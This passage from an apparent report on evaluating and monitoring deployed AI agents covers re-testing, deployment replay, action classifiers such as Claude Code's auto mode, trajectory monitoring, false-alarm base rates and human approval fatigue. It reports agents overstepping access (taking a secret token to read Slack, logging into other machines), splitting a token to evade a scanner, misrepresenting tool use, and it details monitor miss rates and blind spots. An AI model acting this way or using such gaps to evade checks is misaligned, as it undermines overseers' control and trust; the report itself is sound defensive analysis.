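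OpenAI instead released GPT-6 Astra widely and held back some of its functions. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that, after several days of internal tests, the company could not rule out that Astra had reached OpenAI's Critical level. A model at this level can, for example, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human guidance. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. Astra-based models also had to pass alignment tests before staff could use them. OpenAI restricted these models at first, then made them more widely available inside the company as coding agents.

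OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating and set out different levels of access. Ordinary users would get Astra with strong safeguards against cyber misuse. A small group of testers would get its advanced cyber functions, and a programme called Daybreak Blue would later extend these to more defenders. Fortune (2026) reports that the testers include the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, though OpenAI declined to name them. The company said it would widen access once it was confident that Astra had "the right calibration". Outsiders cannot check whether Astra has met that condition, and testers who protect critical infrastructure may not use the model as a criminal with a stolen account would.

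OpenAI also acknowledged that none of the measurements it published with Astra covered a behaviour it had noticed in internal testing, in which its agents communicated with other agents working for the same user in the same harness. AISI's fuller report on Astra's simulated supply-chain attacks, which gave the higher rate, appeared 25 days after the release, too late to affect it.

The safeguards also cause problems for deployers. OpenAI warned that its monitors would sometimes interrupt legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to cyber security. In ChatGPT or Codex the user may be able to review the action and continue, but a task running through the programming interface stops. A company whose purchasing agent uses that interface should test what happens if the agent stops after marking an invoice as paid but before paying it.

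### When to test again

A good evaluation result applies only to the model, harness, tools and kind of work tested. Six kinds of event should lead the deployer to repeat its evaluations.

| Event | Example for the purchasing agent | What to repeat |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | The developer replaces version 4.2 with 4.3 | The full test suite and a replay of past tasks |
| New tool or permission | The agent can now edit supplier records | Tests of the new tool, alone and combined with the old ones |
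| Changed harness | A new way of summarising long tasks drops the spending rule from the model's text | The full suite, including long tasks |
| New kind of use | A second agent starts treating this agent's drafts as approved | New tests based on the new requests |
| Incident | The agent, or another company's agent on the same model, pays a fraudster | A test built from the incident, then the full suite |
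| Fixed date | The first Monday of each quarter | The full suite and a fresh sample of real tasks |

A new kind of use is easy to miss because it may require no change to the agent. In the purchasing scenario from ASD's ACSC and its partners, other agents gradually came to rely on the purchasing agent's outputs and trust its actions, although nobody had assessed it for that role.

There is some evidence that a fixed date is necessary even if the deployer already watches for the other five. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tracked how often OpenAI's models misbehaved in ChatGPT. They found that the median variation during one model's deployment was larger than the median change from one model to the next. Changes to the system prompt (the model's standing instructions) may explain part of this, but a deployer may not hear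 about those either. Rao and colleagues list how often to test among the field's open questions.

### Fixed suites, parallel runs and past incidents

The simplest method is to rerun a fixed suite with the same tasks, harness and grading as before, so that any difference comes from the change under test. The deployer should also rerun the old version rather than rely on its old score. OpenAI cautions that scores from its earlier system cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because its policies, graders and data change. A fixed suite is good at catching the return of a known fault. For Astra, OpenAI reran jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) that it had found in earlier rounds of testing. But a fixed suite tests only for failures that somebody has already thought of.

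In a parallel run, the new version receives the same live requests as the old one, but its actions have no effect. The purchasing agent's harness would record "pay $1,900 to supplier S-2291" and send nothing to the bank. This tests the agent on current requests, including kinds that testers didn't foresee. The difficulty starts after the first blocked action, when the agent needs a reply to continue and the harness has to make up the bank's confirmation. In a long task, the agent's later steps may depend on several made-up replies.

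A deployer can also turn an incident into a test:

1. Rebuild the situation just before the failure, with dummy accounts in place of real ones.
2. Keep whatever tempted or misled the agent, and define exactly which action counts as a failure.
3. Run the old version several times to confirm that it still fails.
4. Run the new version on the same situation, and on variants with different names, tools and targets.

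The variants matter because an agent may learn to avoid one particular trap. After the Hugging Face attack, in which agents had exchanged messages without authorisation, OpenAI built a test with a simulated message board full of improper instructions, such as to disclose private information. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52 per cent of runs and Astra in none. Astra's improvement was smaller on a broader test of whether a model respects barriers such as an "access denied" message, where Sol looked for a way round in 64 per cent of runs and Astra in 19 per cent. These figures are a reason not to judge a model mainly by tests that resemble its developer's last incident, although the smaller improvement may only reflect a difference in difficulty between the tests.

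### Replaying real work on a new model

OpenAI has developed a way to build evaluations from production traffic, meaning the real conversations people have with its products. Williams and colleagues describe the procedure in five steps:

1. Take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, and cut each one off after a user's message.
2. Have the new model write the next response, in conditions as close as possible to the real product.
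3. Search the responses automatically for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Count each known kind with a fixed grading prompt. The resulting rates are the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same grading to real traffic and compare.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) tests this method on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with identifying details removed. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour and froze the forecasts before looking at the real figures, although they had updated their software after the model's release. Across several models, the median error was a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate was 10 in 100,000, a typical forecast might be 15 or about 7.

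OpenAI's usual alternative to replay is a set of difficult prompts that have caused trouble before. Where a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall in 12 of 13 comparable cases, while the difficult prompts did so in 7. Assuming that nothing will change is a tougher baseline. For GPT-5.4, replay was closer than that assumption in 11 of 20 categories, and its overall score was no better. However, it was closer in 8 of the 11 categories that changed substantially, which are the ones a developer most needs to know about.

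The worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its browser as a calculator and presents this as a web search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases in 100,000 responses and later found 35.2, about 21 times as many. They attribute most of this error to differences between the test conditions and the real product. The method can't measure anything rarer than about one in 200,000 messages, so it doesn't replace tests designed to find rare disasters.

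Replay makes tests much harder to recognise. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 to sort conversations into real ones and evaluations, it labelled 5.4 per cent of real traffic and 5.1 per cent of replayed traffic as evaluations, compared with nearly all of the traditional tests.

Agents are harder to replay than chats. The files and websites an agent used last month have changed since, and running an unreleased model on live systems could cause the harm the developer is trying to forecast. Williams and colleagues had another model simulate the tools' replies for about 120,000 coding tasks from OpenAI's own staff. A judge model then compared a real run with a simulated one and had to pick the real one. At first it wrongly picked the simulated run only 11.6 per cent of the time. This rose to 49.5 per cent, almost the 50 per cent expected from guessing, after the researchers gave the simulating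 model the original run, the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services.

When OpenAI later replayed its staff's coding tasks on Astra, the figure was 42.6 per cent. Astra received fewer flags than Sol overall, but OpenAI reports that flags for searching for credentials became more frequent. In one case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and it took a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. A deployer that looked only at the total would have missed this increase, which matters a good deal for an agent with access to a payment system.

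Outside researchers don't have OpenAI's traffic, but they can replay public conversations. Williams and colleagues tried this with 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private data. These were chats, so the result may not carry over to agents. A deployer is better placed because it has its own logs. If the purchasing company deletes prompts and emails after 90 days, it can still replay the last quarter's tasks, which are probably the best guide to the next quarter's.

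### How many tasks a comparison needs

Suppose the current agent fails in 0.5 per cent of tasks, and the company wants to know whether a new version fails in 1 per cent. It accepts a 5 per cent chance of reporting a difference that doesn't exist (the significance level) and wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real doubling (the power). The number of tasks for each version is

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,0.005 \times 0.995 + 0.01 \times 0.99\,]}{(0.01 - 0.005)^2} \approx 4{,}700,$$

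where 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for that significance and power. The company should then expect about 24 failures from the old version and 47 from the new one. With only 500 tasks each, it would expect two or three failures against five, and would detect the doubling only about 15 per cent of the time. A finding of "no significant difference" from such a small test says almost nothing.

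A deployer that handles 10,000 tasks a day has enough data by midday. The purchasing company, with 75 payments a week, would need more than a year of payments for each version. It can't settle the question from its own records, so it has to rely on the developer's figures for rare failures and monitor more common warning signs itself. For example, about 140 tasks per version are enough to detect a rise from 5 to 15 per cent in the share of tasks in which the agent attempts a forbidden tool call.

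Comparing rates of rarer failures takes far more tasks. By the same formula, distinguishing serious-flag rates like Astra's and Sol's (0.063 and 0.135 per cent) takes about 30,000 tasks per model, so OpenAI's sample of 54,218 was large enough to compare the totals. The formula assumes that tasks are independent, so 4,700 near-copies of one invoice would provide much less information than 4,700 different ones.

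Frequent testing also produces false alarms. A company that tests an agent every week at the 5 per cent significance level should expect two or three "significant" differences a year even if nothing has changed. It should repeat the test on new tasks before withdrawing the agent, unless the failure is serious enough to justify stopping it at once.

### What weakens repeated tests

A test suite is saturated when models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. OpenAI retired two sets of cyber tests and two of prompt-injection tests for this reason. Even at the lowest reasoning effort OpenAI tried, Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. Repeating a saturated suite can still reveal a problem, since a drop from 100 to 95 per cent would be worth investigating, but another perfect score is not evidence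 of progress.

Tests can also leak into a model's training data. In one ExploitBench task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and used that instead. OpenAI therefore built a new set from 20 flaws disclosed after Astra's knowledge cutoff. The next model's training data may well include those too. Sometimes the test itself gives away the answer. On a biology test that hid how many of five candidates were correct, some interim versions of the model worked out the answer from the name of a setting, which included "single_true".

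Tests built from incidents have a similar problem, because developers will also want to train the model not to repeat the failure. If they use the same incident for training and testing, a pass may show only that the model has learned that case. Developers can reserve some incidents for testing, but this leaves them with less training material about real failures.

Long tasks make large samples expensive. If each run cost as much as GPT-6 Astra's typical successful run on AISI's hardest network, testing each version with 4,700 runs would cost about $2 million. Few deployers could afford that every quarter. They can run short tests often and save long ones for when the agent gets a new model or a major new permission, but a fault that appears only after hours of work may then go unnoticed between long tests.

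Deployers also may not know that anything has changed. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it launched, so a model can change while its name stays the same. The supplier may also adjust the safeguards around a model, as OpenAI plans to do with the monitors that can stop Astra's tasks. A deployer can ask for a fixed, dated version and for notice of changes, but these may not cover the safeguards.

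The company can also run a small, fixed set of tasks every day and record common behaviour, such as how often the agent asks for approval and how many tool calls it makes. Twenty tasks a day would provide, in a week, the 140 needed to detect a rise from 5 to 15 per cent. If the pattern shifts and the company hasn't changed anything, it should assume that the supplier has, and test the agent as it would a new model version.

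## Detecting out-of-scope actions in live use

A company has to monitor its agent's real work to detect that the agent has just emailed a customer's bank details to a stranger. Running twenty fixed tasks a day may show that the agent's behaviour has changed, but it won't reveal that email. A furniture shop's support agent, for example, can read customers' files because it answers questions about their orders, and it can send email because customers and delivery firms expect replies. Each permission is reasonable alone, but an agent with both can send any customer's file to anyone.

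### A monitoring system, step by step

A monitoring system for this agent could work as follows.

1. The harness copies each message, tool call and result to a separate monitoring service, with a session number so that the service can put them in order.
2. Ordinary software applies fixed rules. It lets through harmless actions, such as searching the product catalogue, and stops ones the shop never wants, such as an email to 500 recipients.
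3. A second model reads whatever the rules didn't settle and scores it, say from 1 to 10, for how likely it is to be out of scope.
4. If the score passes a threshold, a member of staff gets an alert with the relevant part of the trajectory.
5. The service or the staff member acts, by holding the email, pausing the session or letting the agent continue.
6. The staff member records whether the alert was right. The shop uses these verdicts to adjust the rules and the threshold, and turns missed cases into tests.

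Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working system for detecting out-of-scope actions by the company's coding agent. Claude Code originally asked its user to approve each command or file change. In auto mode, software makes most of those decisions. Fixed rules allow file searches, as well as edits inside the project folder, which the user can review and undo. Shell commands, web requests and most other actions go to a classifier, a model that decides whether to block them.

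The classifier works in two stages. The first answers only yes or no and has instructions to block when in doubt. Only the actions it flags go to the second stage, which reads the same text but reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the first stage alone would have blocked 8.5 per cent of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4 per cent. However, on a small set of real out-of-scope actions, adding the second stage raised the share missed from 6.6 to 17 per cent.

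When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer route instead of working around the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and prompts the user. If no user is present, it ends the process.

Anthropic shows the classifier only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It removes the agent's own prose, which might contain a plausible excuse for a bad action, and the tool results, which might contain planted instructions. A separate program scans those results and adds a warning for the agent if they look like an attack. But if a user writes "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the classifier cannot determine without the tool results whether the agent looked up that ID or guessed it.

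Delegation needs extra checks because a helper agent receives its instructions as if they came from the user, so a task the user never wanted looks authorised. The classifier checks the task when the main agent hands it over, and the helper's whole history when the helper returns.

Jenkins and colleagues list four requirements for effective oversight: the power to intervene, enough information to understand the situation, the authority to act, and a procedure to follow. They point out that a supervisor may see only the final output when the important event was an earlier tool call, and that an agent's confident account of its work can encourage the supervisor to accept it. An alert about the support agent should therefore include the customer's request, the file the agent opened, and the recipient and text of the email, rather than the agent's summary of them.

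### Checking before, during and after

The shop can check an action before it happens, follow the task while it runs, or review it afterwards.

| Time of check | Delay for the agent | Main cost | Harm it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before an action | Each checked action waits for a verdict | A model call for every risky action, and interruptions when the verdict is wrong | All of the harm from that action, such as an email to the wrong person |
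| During the task | None, unless the monitor pauses the session | Rereading a trajectory that keeps growing | The later steps, but perhaps not the step that revealed the problem |
| After the task | None | Staff time, which the shop can limit by reviewing a sample | Repetition of the same harm in later sessions |

Checking an action before it runs is worth the delay when nobody can undo the result. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a case at the company in which an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier blocked this and asked the user what to do. If the first check had been a review the next morning, the report would already have been public.

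Monitoring a task as it runs can take a lot of computation. If a task has 200 steps of 400 words each, a monitor that reads the trajectory once, at the end, reads 80,000 words. One that rereads everything after each step reads about 8 million. Rereading only after every twentieth step reduces the total to 440,000 words, but the agent can then take 19 steps before the next check. Storing earlier results can reduce the computation needed for rereading. Most deployers will still want to apply fixed rules to every action, have a model assess the risky ones, and have the full trajectory read at intervals.

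Later review is the only practical way to find some problems. If the support agent refunds one customer £3 too much, nobody will stop the payment, but a monthly total may show that the agent over-refunds every customer who complains twice.

### From single actions to whole trajectories

Suppose a customer asks where her sofa is. The agent opens her file and then emails a delivery firm, both of which are normal actions. But the email contains her phone number and card details, and the recipient's address came from a line that someone planted in an earlier message. A check that covers only the tool and the recipient's domain will pass both actions.

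A better check would search the email for card numbers. The agent could still get the details out by rewording them or spreading them over several emails, much as OpenAI's long-horizon model split a secret token in two to get past a scanner. The shop could also track the agent's earlier actions and, once it has opened a customer's file, let it email only that customer. This would stop the leak, but it would also stop the agent from giving the delivery firm an address. An exception for delivery firms would fix that, but the agent could then send one of them 3,000 addresses in an afternoon, one per email, and each email would look normal on its own.

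Lotfi and Karim (2026), in *Securing Agentic AI*, argue that this is a general weakness and that security has to move from checking actions to checking trajectories. Their two main examples involve no attacker. In one, an agent that allocates capacity on a 5G phone network repeatedly cuts the emergency services' share by a small amount. Every cut passes its local check, but the network eventually misses the recovery time the rules require. In the other, a hospital agent brings forward several discharges. Each is justified, but together they break a rule about how long patients must stay under observation.

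Suppose a rule lets the network agent cut a service's capacity by up to 2 per cent at a time. Twenty cuts of 2 per cent would leave $0.98^{20} \approx 0.67$, or about two-thirds, of the original capacity. A single-action check tests whether each action $a_t$ belongs to a permitted set $A$. Passing it does not guarantee passing a trajectory check, which tests whether the whole history $(a_1, \dots, a_t)$ belongs to a set $S$ of permitted histories.

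The paper describes the problem convincingly, but it is a research agenda and contains no experiments. Existing tools cover parts of the task. Some guards apply fixed rules to single actions, and some newer systems enforce hand-written rules about order and timing. Other programs translate written standards into formal rules, but Lotfi and Karim note that they cannot guarantee a complete or faithful translation. The two also say that current enforcement covers one agent at a time and that most benchmarks contain no written policy to enforce. Nobody has yet shown that a system can take a hospital's care rules and apply them to an agent's whole trajectory without interfering with proper discharges.

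The two kinds of check also differ less than they seem to. A check on the next capacity cut would work if it were given the remaining capacity. The designer needs to choose the right summary of the past, which is easy for network capacity but hard for "deal with this complaint", where no written standard defines a good trajectory. In such cases a deployer has to rely on a model's judgement, which isn't verification in the sense hoped for in the paper.

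The monitor that OpenAI added for its long-horizon model assesses what outcome a series of actions is leading towards. When OpenAI replayed earlier failures with the monitor running, the monitor missed a case in which an agent found that a resource was missing and began logging in to other machines. The agent also tried and failed to access other employees' machines. OpenAI rated the case low-severity, though many companies would want an alert if an employee did the same.

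The replay is hard to interpret because a replayed agent doesn't always repeat its earlier behaviour. OpenAI published neither a catch rate nor a false-alarm rate for the monitor. It says it made the first version deliberately conservative and has since tuned it to interrupt less, so false alarms were presumably a nuisance.

### Catching harm at the right moment

Academic work provides the missing rates, but only on artificial cases. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026) lists two benchmarks that score complete trajectories, TraceSafe and ATBench, and a model trained to diagnose them, AgentDoG. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) describes another benchmark, StepShield, which also measures how early a monitor detects harm.

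Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026) study the timing of alerts in more detail in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*. In one of their cases, the agent drafts an email designed to steal passwords at message 14, commits to sending it at message 25, and mails the stolen data to the attacker at message 68. They call the stretch from message 25 to message 68 the harm window. A first alert at message 1 is too early, because the agent has done nothing wrong yet, and one at message 71 is too late.

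The benchmark contains about 6,200 synthetic conversations and two kinds of attack. In one, the user splits a harmful job into requests that each look harmless. In the other, a tool result contains a planted instruction. The researchers tested 17 monitor set-ups and let each raise false alarms on up to 10 per cent of harmless conversations. The table gives the results for four set-ups that ran on the same model.

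| What the monitor reads and scores | Split jobs caught | Split jobs caught in the window | Planted instructions caught | Planted instructions caught in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message only | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| The whole conversation, scored on what the tasks add up to | 96% | 17% | No workable threshold | No workable threshold |
| The whole conversation, scored on the agent's latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
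| Quotations that another model selects from the conversation | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

These figures support reading the whole trajectory. A monitor that read only the current message missed 22 per cent of the split jobs, while one that scored the same kind of action with the full history missed 6 per cent. But reading more was not enough by itself, because the monitor that scored the tasks in general could not separate planted instructions from harmless conversations. Even at its best threshold, it raised false alarms on 63 per cent of the harmless conversations. For the support agent, this favours a monitor that reads the whole trajectory and scores the agent's next action.

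Timing was much worse. Even the best set-up raised its first alert inside the window for only half of the split jobs, and nearly all the mistimed alerts came too early. Many early alerts still had some value because they came during preparation for the harm, and allowing four extra messages before the window raised the scores by 14 to 27 percentage points. But a monitor that stops the agent automatically would often do so before anyone could point to a harmful act. Pramod and colleagues also chose their thresholds on the same data they used for scoring. With thresholds from separate data, the share of split jobs caught in time fell by about 12 points on average.

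Most of the monitors also raised alerts when the agent had behaved well. The researchers made versions of the harmful conversations in which the agent instead refused at the first harmful step. On most models, monitors that scored the agent's actions flagged 28 to 48 per cent of these versions. A shop with such a monitor would send staff many alerts about requests its agent had rightly refused.

A single model wrote all the agents' replies and tool results in the benchmark, and models also labelled where the harm began in the split jobs. In a check on 40 conversations, two different models agreed on the exact message only 67.5 per cent of the time, so some of the poor timing may reflect uncertain labels. The benchmark also provides little evidence about determined opponents. Attackers and agents can evade monitors, so a deployer has to test the monitor as well as the agent.

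### Why most alerts can be false

A false-alarm rate of 10 per cent may be acceptable for comparing monitors in a laboratory, but it would be useless in a busy service, because harmful sessions are rare there. This is the base-rate problem. Suppose an agent handles a million sessions, of which 100 are harmful. A monitor has 90 per cent recall, which means that it catches 90 of the 100, and it raises false alarms on 1 per cent of harmless sessions. The share of alerts that are right, called precision, is

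$$\frac{0.9 \times 100}{0.9 \times 100 + 0.01 \times 999{,}900} = \frac{90}{10{,}089} \approx 0.9\%.$$

Staff would have to review about 10,000 alerts to find 90 harmful sessions. The next table varies the false-alarm rate, with recall fixed at 90 per cent and an assumed review time of ten minutes per alert.

| False-alarm rate | Alerts | Share that are right | Time to review them all |
|---|---|---|---|
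| 10% | 100,080 | 0.09% | 16,680 hours |
| 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 1,682 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 8% | 182 hours |
| 0.01% | 190 | 47% | 32 hours |

At a false-alarm rate of 0.01 per cent, nearly half the alerts are correct, and one person could review them in a working week. Better recall would help far less, because a monitor that caught all 100 harmful sessions but kept the 1 per cent false-alarm rate would still be right in only 1 per cent of its alerts. Reviewers who see 99 false alarms for every real one are also likely to start dismissing alerts unread, which would undo most of the benefit of the monitor's 90 per cent recall.

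A deployer can improve these odds without a better model, for example by monitoring only the sessions where harm is more likely. Suppose that in 50,000 of the million sessions the support agent both opened a customer's file and emailed an outsider, and that these sessions include 80 of the 100 harmful ones. Running the original monitor on them alone produces about 570 alerts, of which 72 are right. Precision rises from under 1 to about 13 per cent. But the shop misses 28 harmful sessions instead of 10, so it needs some lighter check on the other sessions.

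A second, more careful stage can also help. In Anthropic's figures, that stage removed about 95 per cent of the first stage's false alerts and kept about 89 per cent of its correct ones. If a second stage did equally well on the 10,089 alerts above, it would leave about 470 false alerts and 80 correct ones, a precision of roughly 15 per cent.

A monitor with a low error rate per action can still have a high error rate per session. If it wrongly blocks 0.4 per cent of harmless actions and its errors are independent, it will wrongly block at least one action in about a third of sessions with 100 checked actions ($1 - 0.996^{100} \approx 0.33$). This is tolerable in Claude Code because the agent usually only has to try again after a false block, but it would not be if each block woke an engineer. The threshold should therefore depend on the response: low for an automatic retry, higher for an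 alert to a person, and higher still for suspending a customer's account.

Base rates also matter when interpreting published counts. In OpenAI's replay of 54,218 coding tasks, a false-alarm rate of 0.05 per cent would produce about 27 flags, nearly as many as the 34 serious flags Astra received. The comparison with the older model is still informative, but readers can't tell from the count how often Astra misbehaved unless someone has checked the flags.

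A deployer cannot easily measure how accurate its own monitor is. To be 95 per cent confident that the false-alarm rate is below 0.01 per cent, the deployer would need about 30,000 harmless sessions with no false alarms. Recall, the share of harmful sessions that the monitor catches, is even harder to measure because nobody knows about the ones it missed. If one session in 10,000 is harmful, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of containing no harmful sessions. The practical solution is to insert invented harmful sessions and count how many the monitor catches, although these may be easier to spot than real ones.

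### The accuracy of Claude Code's monitor

The 17 per cent miss rate for Claude Code's classifier is based on only 52 real cases. With about nine misses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 per cent. The set also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected the cases from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented. One user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the classifier treated this as permission to overwrite the project's history.

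Independent testing suggests that unclear instructions are a serious weakness. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code's auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks. According to besthub.dev's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, the study examined 253 actions across 128 scenarios. Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 out-of-scope actions (81 per cent) and blocked 22 of 111 acceptable ones. Some actions never reached the classifier because fixed rules had already allowed them, but even among the 160 that did, the miss rate was 70.3 per cent.

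The 17 and 81 per cent miss rates come from different kinds of cases. Ji and colleagues chose jobs in which the limits of the user's permission were hard to determine, while Anthropic's cases were clear enough for someone to object. Neither figure is the miss rate for ordinary work, which depends on how often users give vague instructions, and deployers can influence how often that happens. An instruction such as "Delete the three branches I created today", unlike "tidy up", is specific enough for the classifier to compare with the agent's command.

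Anthropic has since strengthened the classifier. Apollo Research, which also tested Astra, spent two weeks inserting synthetic attacks into real coding trajectories. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic, which then gave the classifier more context, such as whether a code repository was public. Apollo retested the classifier on attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, and missed about 2 per cent of those the old one had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 per cent, according to Anthropic. This is better evidence than OpenAI's replay of known incidents because Anthropic had not seen the attacks, but they were still synthetic.

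A separate test gives little evidence of how much the monitor adds, because the models already resisted nearly all of the attacks without it. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic hired, ran 72 prompt-injection scenarios ten times each, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. With the permission checks switched off, attacks on Anthropic's latest models still succeeded only 0.09 per cent of the time.

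Anthropic also compared sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3 per cent of the sessions where users approved actions by hand, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. The lower rate in auto mode is encouraging, but users chose their own mode, perhaps according to the task. Because the comparison covers only flagged sessions, it also doesn't measure the risk of harm in an ordinary session under either mode.

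### How people approve and interrupt

A monitor's accuracy has to be compared with that of the people it replaces. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was measuring. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused the command. The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89 per cent), including 800 that testers had approved. Testers refused six that the classifier let through.

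The study also measured approval fatigue. Testers refused about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. They were working in a test environment with no code of their own to lose, so developers with a live database may be more careful. But developers don't seem to refuse much either. Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission requests, though most requests are probably harmless and deserve approval. As of June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether.

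Users are much more critical of plans, rejecting 39 per cent of those Claude Code presents for approval. Some of these rejections will be about quality rather than safety, but a plan lets the user judge the whole task at once, which may make a harmful combination of steps visible. The support agent's "I will open all 40 complaint files and send them to the delivery firm" is easier to reject than 40 separate requests to open a file.

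Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines how people supervise agents in ordinary use, drawing on two sets of data from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, but that is only one product, which people use mostly for programming. It also took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API, which other companies use to build agents. That sample covers thousands of customers but consists of separate actions rather than whole sessions. Claude classified the data because privacy rules prevented staff from reading it.

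The study measured autonomy by the length of a turn, the time from when Claude Code starts work until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was smooth, with no jumps when Anthropic released new models, so Anthropic thinks that growing trust and more ambitious tasks explain part of it. Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, because a faster model can finish a turn sooner without being less autonomous.

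Claude Code users approved fewer actions manually and interrupted more often as they gained experience. New users let it run without manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40 per cent. The share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5 to about 9 per cent. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but the company acknowledges that experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. Most interruptions weren't about security. The most common reason, at 32 per cent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction, and another 17 per cent came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

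Claude Code also stopped on its own to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than users interrupted it. These questions are useful because they come before the action, but they can't replace a monitor. An agent that is wrongly confident or following a planted instruction has no reason to ask.

These habits have probably changed since the study, because Claude Code then asked for approval by default. By November 2026, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026). Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* says that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Much of that increase must come from the software asking fewer questions, so it doesn't show that users have become nine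 times more confident. It does mean that the classifier now has to catch more of the out-of-scope actions.

About 80 per cent of the tool calls in the wider sample came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, and 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. Only 0.8 per cent appeared irreversible, but that is still about 8,000 actions. Human involvement was lower on complex tasks, at 67 per cent of calls compared with 87 per cent on the simplest. Anthropic regards its estimates of involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes identified a person where there was none. Some of the riskiest calls may have been tests rather than real work.

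Anthropic had no reliable way to link separate requests from other companies' agents into sessions. If the furniture shop's harness opens a customer's file in one request and sends the email in another without including the earlier history, the developer may not be able to tell that the same agent did both.

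## Covering agents that no single party can see in full

Everyone involved in an agent's work, including the developer, sees only part of it. Suppose a fraudster sends a customer of the furniture shop a delivery notice containing a hidden instruction, and she forwards it to the shop's support agent. The agent obeys the instruction and emails another customer's file to the fraudster, then books a van through a delivery firm's tool as usual.

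| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see | What it may therefore miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The text sent to the model and the replies, for as long as it keeps them | Whether the email arrived, and which requests belong to one task | That two ordinary-looking requests add up to a leak |
| Cloud host | The account, the machine and its network connections | Why the agent made a connection | A leak through the shop's normal mail server |
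| Deployer (the shop) | The harness log, with tool calls and results | Other companies' agents, and what suppliers do with its data | The same fraud at other shops |
| Tool provider (the delivery firm) | Calls to its own tool and the credential used | The customer's request and the agent's other actions | That an attacker is steering the agent behind a valid booking |
| User (the customer who wrote) | Her own messages and the agent's answers | The other file and the email | That her message caused the leak |
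| Affected outsider (the other customer) | The effect, such as a scam call quoting her order number | That an agent was involved, and whose | Whom to complain to |

If a fraudster sends the same notice to customers of 200 shops, each shop sees at most one strange email. A developer whose model all 200 use could find the pattern, but only if it keeps the text long enough to compare the cases. The scam calls may begin months later, after some of the logs have been deleted.

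### Open-weight models run privately

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published its weights, the numbers produced by training, so anyone can download and run it. A hospital might run such a model to keep patient records on its own machines. It can log everything the model writes, including its reasoning, and add its own monitors. But the developer sees none of this activity, and a criminal can run the same model without any monitor.

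Capabilities that a developer monitors today may soon be available in open-weight models. In May, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that the most capable open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap was 8 points on Epoch's index of general capability, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and monitors all the tool-using work that outside customers do with it. If the four-month lag held, an open-weight model of similar general ability would appear in early January 2027.

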